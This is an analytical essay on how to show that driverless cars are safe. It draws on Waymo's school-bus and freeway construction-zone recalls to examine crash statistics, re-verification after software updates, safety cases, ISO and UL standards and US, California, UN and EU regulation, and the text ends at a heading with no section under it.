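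Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in mid-2026, and meets a school bus with its signals on once every 50,000 miles, or 4,000 times a year. Suppose also that one in 100 illegal passes injures a child, and that the fleet otherwise has Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At the human benchmark of 3.77, the fleet would have 754 injury crashes a year.

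| Share of buses passed illegally | Illegal passes a year | Children injured | All injury crashes | Below human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 134 | 82.2% |
| 5% | 200 | 2 | 136 | 82.0% |
| 100% | 4,000 | 40 | 174 | 76.9% |

A car that failed to stop for one school bus in 20 would have almost the same crash record as one that always stopped. Chance alone can change a yearly total of 134 crashes by more than 20 in either direction, so nobody would notice two extra. Even a car that never stopped for a school bus would have an injury-crash rate 77 per cent below the human benchmark.

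Many failures do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour behind its school-bus recall, so those violations did not change its crash rate. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so a car driving into closed freeway lanes would not affect the result, however often it happened.

A developer can instead calculate a failure rate per encounter. In the example, showing that a car passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses requires 3,000 encounters without a failure. Those encounters would take 150 million miles of driving, or nine months at 3.9 million miles a week. Staging them on a test track would be much quicker but less realistic.

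### Fewer injuries and known hazards

Some people argue that the measured reduction in injuries matters more than any other evidence. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed data from nearly 100 million Waymo miles and called for wider adoption. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The article also cites a RAND study which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

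On this view, delay also harms people. Waymo's figures imply that if its fleet stopped for a week and human drivers covered the same 3.9 million miles, there would be about 12 more injury crashes. Nobody can identify in advance the people who would be hurt, but their injuries would be as real as those of a child hurt at a school bus.

One objection is that the human average is too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) says that being safer than human drivers is "better than nothing" but still unacceptable. Teoh and colleagues also write that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe.

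A more fundamental objection is that an average combines benefits and risks that fall on different people. Passengers and other drivers may gain most from a robotaxi fleet, while children at a school bus bear the risk of this defect, which they did not choose and the operator knows about. Few people would let a carmaker leave a known brake fault in one model because its cars crashed less than average overall. Waymo makes the claim that its cars are safe enough in its safety case, before it releases the software, and does not claim that its crash statistics show this.

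The two positions conflict only if removing the hazard causes other harm. In the school-bus example, corrected software would spare two children a year without taking any cars off the road. Until it was ready, the operator could keep its cars away from bus routes at school times. Suppose this removed 2 per cent of the fleet's miles for a year and human drivers drove them instead. The benchmark implies about 12 more injury crashes, so a person who counted all injuries equally would not restrict the cars. But it implies only about 0.8 more crashes with a serious injury. If both children would have been seriously hurt, a person who counted only serious injuries would restrict the cars. A person who gave special weight to known hazards might restrict them whichever injuries were counted.

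The choice is easier if the cars can take other streets instead of staying in the depot. Human drivers would then take over few of the cars' miles, so the operator could protect the children with almost no increase in other injuries.

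## What evidence survives a software update

Operators usually remove a known hazard by changing the software, and after each change some of the existing evidence about the car is out of date. In 2026, Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet to keep the cars out of freeway construction zones, and four months later they were driving into closed lanes again.

### The freeway recalls

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, describes the first incidents. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved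 how its operation responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo attributed the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car that recognises a closure but drives through the cones to avoid debris has a planning problem, while a car that does not interpret the cones as a closure has a perception problem. The "and/or" does not specify how many of the 13 cars had each problem, and Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

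The field was still blank in the amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July, but Waymo had added details of the remedy. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, slowed the car when it might be in one, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help. It started installing the software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Holt (2026) reported the return a month later in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

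*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight more incidents with closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November. California cited two of them, which Associated Press (2026) dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a construction zone, which CBS News places on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them.

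On 6 November, Waymo also narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked as closed with cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. Waymo then added more limits, which covered all 4,488 cars by 11 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

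On the same day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo suspended freeway driving in its other markets too, and on 19 November it filed a new recall over the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents. By 30 November, the date of Rivers's article, it had no final remedy.

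### What would have shown that the remedy worked

Waymo's incident counts alone cannot show whether the remedy worked, because the cars may have met more closures in autumn than in spring. Waymo listed 13 incidents over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. By autumn the fleet had grown and freeway service had spread to Austin, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. If the cars met five times as many closures in autumn, the failure rate per closure fell by more than 80 per cent.

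Waymo therefore needed to count the closures its cars met as well as the ones they entered. If the old software entered one closure in 100, about 300 closures passed without an entry would be good evidence of some improvement. The closures should be at different places and times. Seven cars that pass the same row of cones on the same night are closer to one test than to seven, because they run the same software and see nearly the same scene.

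The two suspected causes need separate tests. To test perception, engineers could replay recordings of many closures and check whether the software recognises each one. To test priorities, they could give the planner the lane closure as an input, put debris or a stopped truck in the open lane, and check that the car brakes instead of moving through the cones. A third set of tests would combine the two, since a truck that hides half the cones may delay the car's recognition of the closure.

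An update that fixes one hazard can also create others. The new software slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, so a false alarm can slow the car on an open freeway. If the fleet drove 500,000 freeway miles a week and had a false alarm every 10,000 miles, cars would slow needlessly in fast traffic 50 times a week. Giving construction zones more priority also lowers the priority of other hazards, so engineers would have to repeat the tests for debris, stopped vehicles and sudden braking ahead.

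The definition of a failure has to stay the same across updates. For aircraft that taxi using machine learning, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) recommends that engineers who relax a safeguard during operation continue to count failures by the original requirement. The June recall was for cars entering construction zones and driving "at speed" in them. Because the remedy slowed the cars, a count of entries at speed could fall even if just as many cars entered.

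Alternatively, the remedy may have worked in June and a later release may have undone it. Engineers could test this by running the June software on sensor recordings from the autumn incidents. If the June software also planned a path into the closed lanes, the remedy was incomplete. If it avoided them, a change after June is the likelier cause. The November recall also covers cars with Waymo's sixth-generation ADS, which has different sensors and was not part of the June recall, so evidence from fifth-generation cars might not have applied to them.

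Waymo may have done all of this, but its recall reports describe the remedy without giving test results. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The announcement, as CBS News reported it, did not specify a failure rate or a number of closures.

Restrictions also need evidence that they work. The limits of 6 November were meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, which works only if the operator knows where the closures are. Waymo had a similar problem with floods. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on all affected cars by 20 April as an interim remedy for its flooding recall, according to a letter from NHTSA. But in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. A ban on all freeways is much easier to verify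 because this requires only a map.

### Proofs, contracts, simulations and miles after an update

A safety proof applies to updated software only if its assumptions still hold. The rule for accelerating towards an obstacle requires 20.4 metres of free distance at 10 metres per second if the software decides every half-second. If a new release with a larger neural network needs 0.6 seconds, the required distance rises to 22.0 metres. A monitor that still checks for 20.4 metres no longer guarantees safety, even though its own code hasn't changed. If engineers retrain a detector that has a contract with the control subsystem, they need to recheck only whether the detector meets that contract.

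Simulation results apply only to the version that produced them, so engineers have to rerun the tests after an update. They can keep the scenarios, but these become less useful with time. Engineers also have to repeat any falsification search, because it finds the situations in which one version is weak, and the next version may be weak elsewhere. Importance sampling weights remain correct, because they depend on traffic and the test plan, not on the software. But if the old version failed mostly at dusk and the new one fails mostly in low sun, a plan that concentrates on dusk will produce few of the new failures, and the estimate will become very uncertain.

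Past miles are the hardest evidence to renew after a software update. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts calculations that assume a constant failure rate, such as RAND's, if neither the vehicle nor the statistics of its operating conditions change. Both change for a robotaxi fleet. Suppose a fleet drives 90 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, then 10 million miles on a new release with 1.2. The combined rate is 0.66, which hides that the cars now on the road have injury crashes at twice the earlier rate.

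### Tracing and testing a change

Engineers can save work by identifying which evidence an update affects. In a change impact analysis, they list everything that differs between two versions, including code, network weights, training data, maps, settings and hardware. They trace which components use each changed item, which requirements and assumptions depend on those components, and which tests and proofs support those requirements and assumptions. They then redo those tests and proofs and record why the rest of the evidence still applies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists change management among the supporting processes that ISO 26262 requires.

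The analysis works well for handwritten code, where a tool can list every function that reads a changed variable. It works less well for a retrained network, because every weight may have changed and every output could be different. Engineers can instead run both versions on the same recorded scenes and examine those in which the plans differ. If the plans differ in 0.1 per cent of a million freeway scenes, a team can review those 1,000 scenes in a week or two. But the comparison covers only recorded scenes, and each scene only up to the point where the new version would have acted differently.

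A regression suite is a collection of tests that every release must pass. Engineers add a test for each requirement and for each failure they have fixed, so that an old fault cannot return unnoticed. The total score can improve even when an update introduces new failures. Suppose the old version passes 980 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 985. The new version may have fixed 15 of the 20 old failures and introduced 10 others, any of which could be as serious as the school-bus problem. Engineers therefore need to check each test that used to pass and now fails.

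Test suites also grow out of past failures, so they represent unknown ones poorly. After June, a sensible suite would have included cars driving past ramp closure signs and between cones. It would not have included a highway patrol car weaving across the lanes to slow traffic unless somebody had thought of that case.

### Silent running and staged release

Developers can also test a new version on real roads before it controls the car. In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and makes plans while the old version or a person drives. Its plans do not reach the steering or brakes.

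Predictions are easier to test than plans, because the software can compare a forecast with what the other road user then did. Salako and Muhammad explain the difficulty with plans for a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre and the car carries it out, the outcome shows whether that was right. If it intervenes, for example by braking, a safe outcome does not show that the intervention was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

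In silent running, the new version plans while the old one drives. If the new version would brake but the old one continues, the next sensor reading shows a scene that the new version would never have created. Silent running is therefore open-loop evaluation on fresh data, and it cannot reveal errors that build up over successive actions. It could still have caught many of the freeway failures, because a plan that leads between two cones is wrong before the car moves.

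The next step is to install the new version on a few cars. Suppose a release causes a dangerous failure once every 100,000 miles in a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week. It would cause 39 failures a week if installed on every car, but only about one every two and a half weeks if installed on 1 per cent of them.

A small first stage helps because people need time to notice a problem and react. If the operator could withdraw the release immediately after the first failure, there would be one failure with or without a small first stage. But if it takes six weeks, about as long as Waymo took to identify the school-bus behaviour after the first known event, the full fleet would have 234 failures and the small group two.

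A staged release tests an update only in the situations that the early cars meet. If those cars drive on city streets by day, the developer learns nothing about how the update handles freeway closures at night, however many weeks pass. Each stage should therefore end after a set number of relevant encounters, such as 300 closures, rather than on a set date. If only 1 per cent of the fleet has the update, reaching that number could take so long that the developer would do better to set up closures on a test track.

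### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation No. 156 has governed vehicle software updates since January 2021. It applies in the countries that have adopted it, which include Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. It requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system. An approval authority audits the system and certifies it for up to three years.

The manufacturer must be able to identify the software version on each vehicle, find the vehicles an update is for, and confirm that the update is compatible with them. It must assess and record whether the update affects any system the authority approved or anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

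The regulation also requires a process for identifying how the updated system and other systems depend on each other. This requirement makes change impact analysis a legal duty and in principle covers the kind of coupling behind the school-bus recall. But the regulation does not prescribe how many scenarios to simulate or how far to drive, and a manufacturer can follow its process carefully and still overlook a dependence. A version record is still useful, because without one nobody can tell which miles were driven with which software.

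### Carrying some confidence forward

If every update made the evidence from past driving worthless, a developer that releases software every few weeks could never accumulate enough. The reliability researchers Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Xingyu Zhao, and colleagues, have worked on a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports and leaves everything else open. The method then calculates the confidence that remains under the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

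Suppose an assessor believes, because of proofs and tests, that a car has no fault that could make it enter a closed lane, and gives this a probability of θ. The fleet then drives n miles without such a failure. If there is a fault after all, let s be the probability that the fleet would still have driven those n miles without a failure. The probability of driving another m miles without one is

(θ + (1 − θ)s^(1 + m/n)) / (θ + (1 − θ)s).

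Nobody knows s, so the assessor uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest result. The table shows that result for two values of θ.

| Initial confidence θ | Another n miles without failure | Another n/10 miles without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 82.8% | at least 97.4% |
| 90% | at least 97.4% | at least 99.6% |

Past driving therefore supports stronger claims about a short distance ahead than about a long one. According to Salako and Muhammad's summary, Bishop and colleagues combined this with staged deployment in a method called confidence bootstrapping. The fleet starts small, so that the risk is small while confidence is low, and grows as failure-free driving accumulates. The value of θ must come from something other than the driving itself, because if θ is zero, the guaranteed probability is also zero. The calculation also assumes that the software and the conditions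 stay the same.

To carry confidence across an update, the assessor also needs the premise that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is 95 per cent sure that the old version's failure rate was below some limit, and 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, then the assessor can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version's rate is below the limit (0.95 + 0.90 − 1). Driving with the new version can then raise this figure. Salako and Muhammad cite two studies that carry evidence across changes to a vehicle in this way. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a "no-worse-than" premise to a change in operating conditions, such as from autumn and winter to spring and summer, and weights the new evidence separately.

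The calculation relies on a judgement that the update introduces no harmful interaction. It cannot detect when that judgement is wrong, and the people who make it may have overlooked an interaction. Before August 2025, Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles without a driver. An assessor with good test results for the new prediction method could reasonably have been 99 per cent sure that it was no worse than the old one. The old miles would then have carried over almost in full, although they contained no information about how the new method would behave beside a school bus.

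The premise that the new version is no worse is also easier to defend on average than in every situation. A developer could truthfully claim a lower overall crash rate after an update that made its cars dangerous near construction workers. Suppose an assessor distinguishes 200 kinds of situation and is 99.9 per cent sure, for each, that the new version is no worse. The probability that it is no worse in all of them could be as low as 80 per cent.

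New driving can expose a broken premise if it includes encounters that test that premise. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent probability that an interaction makes the car enter one in 100 of the closures it encounters. If the car encounters 100 closures without entering any, the probability falls to 3.9 per cent, and after 300 it falls to 0.5 per cent. Ten million miles without encountering a closure would leave it at 10 per cent.

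The records must be detailed enough to show the difference between versions. Salako and Muhammad give an example of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, of which two were false alarms and two were missed dangers. If a log records only the total of four failures, a new version with four missed dangers looks just as good. They show that even an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They recommend that each record include the software version and the driving conditions where practicable.

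### One network from sensors to path

All of these methods are easier to apply when a system is divided into parts. An end-to-end driving system may be a single network that turns sensor data into a path. Some of the newest are vision-language-action models, which build on a model trained on text and images and can accept instructions or explain a decision in words. In 2025, Nvidia released Alpamayo-R1, which produces written reasoning along with a path, and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began installing another such model in customers' cars for use under a driver's supervision.

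When a single network replaces separate subsystems, the data they would have passed to each other become internal numbers without an agreed meaning. A perception contract that requires the reported distance to be at most 5 per cent too long can't be applied if the network reports no distance. Developers can add an output that lists objects and distances, but unless the path depends on that list, the list can be correct and the path still wrong. Similarly, a model might output text saying that the lane is closed and still produce a path into it. Software can flag that contradiction, but even if the text and the path agree, the text may not describe how the network chose the path.

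Retraining the network can change any of the car's behaviours, so a change impact analysis has to list all of them. For example, adding 10,000 recordings of construction zones adjusts weights that also affect how the car treats cyclists. In the experiment with the learned planner PlanTF, new training data made closed-loop driving worse in all 12 runs. PlanTF is a small planner, not a complete driver, and a company would test new versions and discard bad ones, but the result shows that adding data can make a new version worse.

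Developers of these systems reply that interfaces between modules create dangers of their own. In Tempe, the predictor lost the pedestrian's history because perception had changed her label, and a network without labels could not have failed in exactly that way. They also argue that training everything together for the final path avoids detectors that score well but lead to bad driving, and that a model trained on a wide range of text and images may cope better with unfamiliar situations. They prefer to test the whole car, since its overall safety is what matters, by running large numbers of closed-loop simulations for each release.

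Much of this argument is right, and contracts certainly did not prevent the failures in modular systems. But it supports a way of building and testing each version, and gives little reason to rely on evidence from the previous one. If any behaviour can change, the developer has to repeat nearly all the tests after every retraining. That may be practical in simulation, but not for evidence that takes months of driving to collect.

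### Hybrid designs

Several companies keep some structure for this reason. In December 2025, Waymo described a large learned model whose parts are trained together but that still outputs objects and road features, and a separate layer that checks the chosen path. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia presented a driver-assistance system in which an end-to-end network drives and a conventional safety system runs beside it. Both designs resemble the combination of a complex planner, a runtime monitor and a simple controller that Salako and Muhammad call "Doer/Checker/Fallback".

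The path then serves as an interface between the network and the checker, and this interface stays the same when the network is retrained. If the checker has its own sensors and software, engineers can replace the network without repeating the checker's proof. Developers can also freeze part of a network and retrain the rest. If they freeze the part that detects objects, it still produces the same outputs for a given image, so its earlier test results remain valid.

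However, a simple checker covers only simple rules. A closed freeway lane may be empty for half a mile, so a checker that looks only for obstacles would approve a collision-free path between the cones. To reject that path, the checker has to recognise the closure, which requires the kind of learned perception it was designed to work without.

Evidence about a checker also depends on what the network proposes. Suppose a checker misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the old network proposes ten dangerous paths per million miles, one gets through every 100 million miles. If a retrained network drives more smoothly but proposes 100 per million, one gets through every 10 million miles, even though the checker and its proof haven't changed. Developers can measure the change early, because the checker rejects paths far more often than cars crash. A rise in rejections during silent running would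 be a good reason to stop a release before it controls any car.

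## What must be shown before deployment

A developer that wants to run driverless cars among people has to combine its proofs, tests, contracts and mileage into one argument about the whole vehicle. Strong evidence for one claim in that argument may be irrelevant to another.

### Seven claims

A complete argument needs at least the following claims.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that cannot |
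|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the hazards | Hazard analysis such as STPA, records of crashes and violations, searches in simulation | Proofs about hazards already on the list |
| The specification is adequate | Comparison with traffic law and real streets, review by people such as police and school officials | Proofs or tests that the software meets the specification |
| Each component meets its contract | Proofs for planning and control, error bounds from representative runs for perception | Average precision or average path error |
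| The contracts together imply safe driving | A proof that each guarantee covers the next assumption, closed-loop tests of the complete car | Separate test reports for each component |
| The assumptions hold in the ODD | Measurements of delays, braking, weather and traffic there | More runs of a simulator that shares the assumptions |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimated injury rates, an account of who bears the risk, and a reasoned decision by someone answerable for it | A count of tests passed |
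| The developer will notice if the argument fails in service | Drills with planted faults, indicators with fixed limits | A period without crashes |

A gap in any of these claims can invalidate the rest. If a developer is 99 per cent confident in each of the seven claims, its confidence that all seven hold could be as low as 93 per cent (1 − 7 × 0.01).

Showing that a list of hazards is complete is especially hard, but two teams working separately can estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and the other finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The second team has found 62.5 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 80 in total. The two lists together contain 65, so about 15 are missing. The true number of missing hazards is probably higher, because a hazard that is obvious to one team is likely to be obvious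 to the other.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a moral question. Evidence can show how large the risk is and who bears it, but not how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it.

### A small safety case for school buses

A safety case sets out the claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires it to be a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.

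Suppose a developer wants to show that its car illegally passes fewer than 10 in every 10,000 stopped school buses it meets in one city. The specification requires the car to stop for a bus whose signals are on and stay stopped until they go off. The design includes a gate, a small program between planning and control that blocks every command to move while the perception system classifies the signals as on. The developer divides the permitted failures among the possible causes.

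| Claim | Evidence | Failures allowed per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports the signals by the time the car is 40 metres away, and keeps reporting them until they go off | 6,000 varied encounters without a failure | 5 |
| The car then stops before the bus | Proof of the stopping distance, and 30,000 simulated approaches with delays and braking measured on a track | 1 |
| The gate holds the car while perception reports the signals | Proof of the gate's logic, and 30,000 tests of the finished software | 1 |
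| Remote workers do not wrongly release the car | Records showing that the car asks for help in at most 2 per cent of encounters, and 300 staged questions without a wrong answer | 2 |
| Nothing else makes the car pass the bus (weakest step) | Hazard analysis and a review of past violations | 1 |

At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 31 metres to stop, so 40 metres leaves about 9 metres to spare. As with errors in successive frames, the developer can add up the allowances even if the failures are related.

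The tests support each of the first four allowances with 95 per cent confidence, so confidence in all four together could be as low as 80 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, the developer would have to be 98.75 per cent sure of each, which takes about 46 per cent more tests.

The last row is the weakest because no test supports its number, which is the one failure the developer had left to allocate. Such a row can hide cases like the Atlanta incident, in which the car came out of a side street towards the right side of the bus, where the stop arm and the flashing lights may be hard to see. If the 6,000 encounters were all approaches from ahead or behind, they would provide no evidence about this case.

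The last row would be even weaker without the gate, because the developer would have to show that none of the car's features, including the one for making way, can ever move the car past a loading bus. A new predictor could make that claim false. With the gate, the claim does not depend on the predictor or on a complete list of features, although a wrong report from perception would still open the gate.

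### ISO and UL standards

ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), is one of several standards that describe what a developer should analyse and document. It requires engineers to rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could prevent harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, of which D has the strictest requirements. Engineers then set safety goals, derive requirements from them, and test the parts, their integration and the complete vehicle. For software at levels C and D, the standard recommends formal verification but accepts other methods. Some hazards would get a higher level in a car without a driver than in an ordinary car, because the driver is one of the main means of preventing harm.

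ISO 21448, published in 2022, requires the developer to search for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a design limitation into dangerous behaviour. The developer must also set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, test known dangerous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and keep monitoring the vehicles in use.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety requirements for learned components, the selection and checking of training and test data, the argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring after release. It does not set a minimum accuracy for pedestrian detectors. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the complete ADS at Levels 3 and 4, from design through verification and validation to operation. Both documents are in forms that ISO uses for subjects still under development, so they are less settled than full standards.

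UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, reached its third edition in 2023. It is the only one of the five built entirely around the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address or justify omitting, and it requires an independent assessment and indicators for checking the case against experience on the road. Like the others, it does not specify how well a system must drive to pass.

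A developer that followed all five standards would probably have asked how a new predictor affects the rule for school buses. But the standards let the developer choose the tests, so a team could conform and still test with only one bus and one car.

### Waymo's readiness process

Waymo has published more than most of its competitors about how it decides to release software. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) divides the safety work into three layers: the vehicle's hardware, the behaviour of the automated driving system, and operations such as remote assistance. For each new version or area, Waymo analyses the hazards, tests how the car avoids collisions in staged and simulated scenarios, simulates longer drives and tests cars on public roads. Senior managers then review the results, using judgement as well as numerical targets.

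*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a safety case and adds a separate assessment of whether the evidence and argument are credible. A 2025 paper from the company proposes criteria for approving a release, including predicted collision risk, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and how often the car impedes traffic.

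The last two criteria conflicted at school buses. A release whose cars made way more readily could score better overall even if it did worse at school buses, because loading school buses are rare. The review would therefore also need a minimum score for each important situation. The papers explain the method but do not include pass marks or results for particular releases, so outsiders cannot tell how the August 2025 release scored or whether its review covered school buses.

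### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

A 2006 air accident lends the objection some support. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that those preparing it had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. People assessing a robotaxi fleet with a good crash record could make the same assumption.

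One option is to have people outside the developer review the safety case. Their review helps most when they can see the raw data and have a reason to find faults, and less when the developer chooses them, pays them and decides which documents they read.

Another reply is to record in the safety case any reason a claim might be false, which engineers call a "defeater". In the school-bus example, one defeater is that a car approaching from the side may not detect the signals. The developer must either answer each defeater with evidence or leave it open for reviewers to see. This makes inconvenient doubts harder to forget, but the safety case will still omit any that nobody thought of.

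Performance indicators can help test a safety claim by comparing it with what happens on the road. Suppose a developer claims that its vehicles illegally pass fewer than 10 in 10,000 stopped school buses, but the fleet meets 300 and illegally passes three. If the claim were true, three or more illegal passes would happen by chance less than once in 250 such samples. The developer should then treat the claim as false, even before it knows the cause. It must set the limit before the data arrive, since a company under pressure could otherwise find reasons not to count each violation.

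Leveson's objection therefore seems right about safety cases that nobody tries to refute, but it is a weaker argument against requiring safety cases at all. Without a written case, a developer would still make many of the same assumptions, and reviewers would have more trouble finding them.

### Federal law and California's permits

US federal law does not require approval before driverless service. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and protection in a crash. They include no test of whether a car recognises a school bus. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 of these standards apply to unconventional vehicles, particularly those with automated driving systems. Once cars are on the road, NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect that poses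 an unreasonable risk.

California requires a permit for deployment. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reports in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that its new rules were approved on 28 April 2026. The law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi operators did not change.

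California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case before running a driverless passenger car commercially. The description must cover functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety, and follow relevant standards. The rules do not name the standards, but the first three subjects match ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The department may consult outside experts about the case. The manufacturer must also certify that the ADS is designed to obey traffic law and cannot drive outside its ODD.

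The manufacturer must also have tested its cars for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD. This can reveal common problems, but it is very weak statistical evidence. Even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. At the earlier example's rate of one loading school bus every 50,000 miles, the cars would meet one. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one, up to 400,000 of which may be in other states.

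A deployment permit does not expire. The manufacturer needs an amended permit to add a type of road or a new area, raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, add a vehicle model, change the hours of operation, or remove a restriction. For an ordinary car, an amendment requires an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. Software updates are not on the list, so Waymo could replace its prediction method across the whole fleet without an amended permit, provided that none of the listed conditions changed.

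The DMV can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. It can also suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their automated driving system. The power to suspend might have made little difference in the school-bus case, because Waymo had updated every car before it filed the recall.

### The UN rules and European approval

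In June 2026, the United Nations forum approved two sets of rules with similar content, because its members belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States and China. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June.

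Neither UN Regulation 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation had made a safety case compulsory everywhere by early December 2026. Regulation 185 was still a draft because the treaty's members had six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and it takes effect only if no more than one-fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). For the Global Technical Regulation, each country must start its own legislative process, and a country that decides it cannot adopt the rules must explain why (NHTSA, 2026).

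The United States could adopt the regulation without requiring approval before sale. MEMA (2026), the association of US vehicle suppliers, notes that NHTSA wrote parts of an earlier UN regulation into federal law in 2024 and kept self-certification. NHTSA could do the same with this one. A manufacturer would then have to prepare a safety case but might not need approval before putting its cars on the road.

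The UN rules require an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the ADS. Simulators and other test environments must also meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly describes a "safety assurance" approach. This approach suits systems that differ greatly in design, but the result depends on how well the authority's reviewers can judge a safety argument. A June 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each simulator's limitations and explain how the ADS responds to failures, for example through backup systems that work differently.

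In the European Union, an approval authority in one member state must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. UN regulations are part of this system, according to the European Commission (2025), so Regulation 185 could become one route to approval. Since 2022, the EU has also had its own rules for fully automated vehicles, in Regulation 2022/1426. These combine a review of the safety argument with tests and reporting from service, and at first covered only small series. They include, as an example, a limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation. A fleet averaging 25 mph would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show this through driving alone, so a manufacturer has to rely mainly on other evidence before approval.

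### Britain and China

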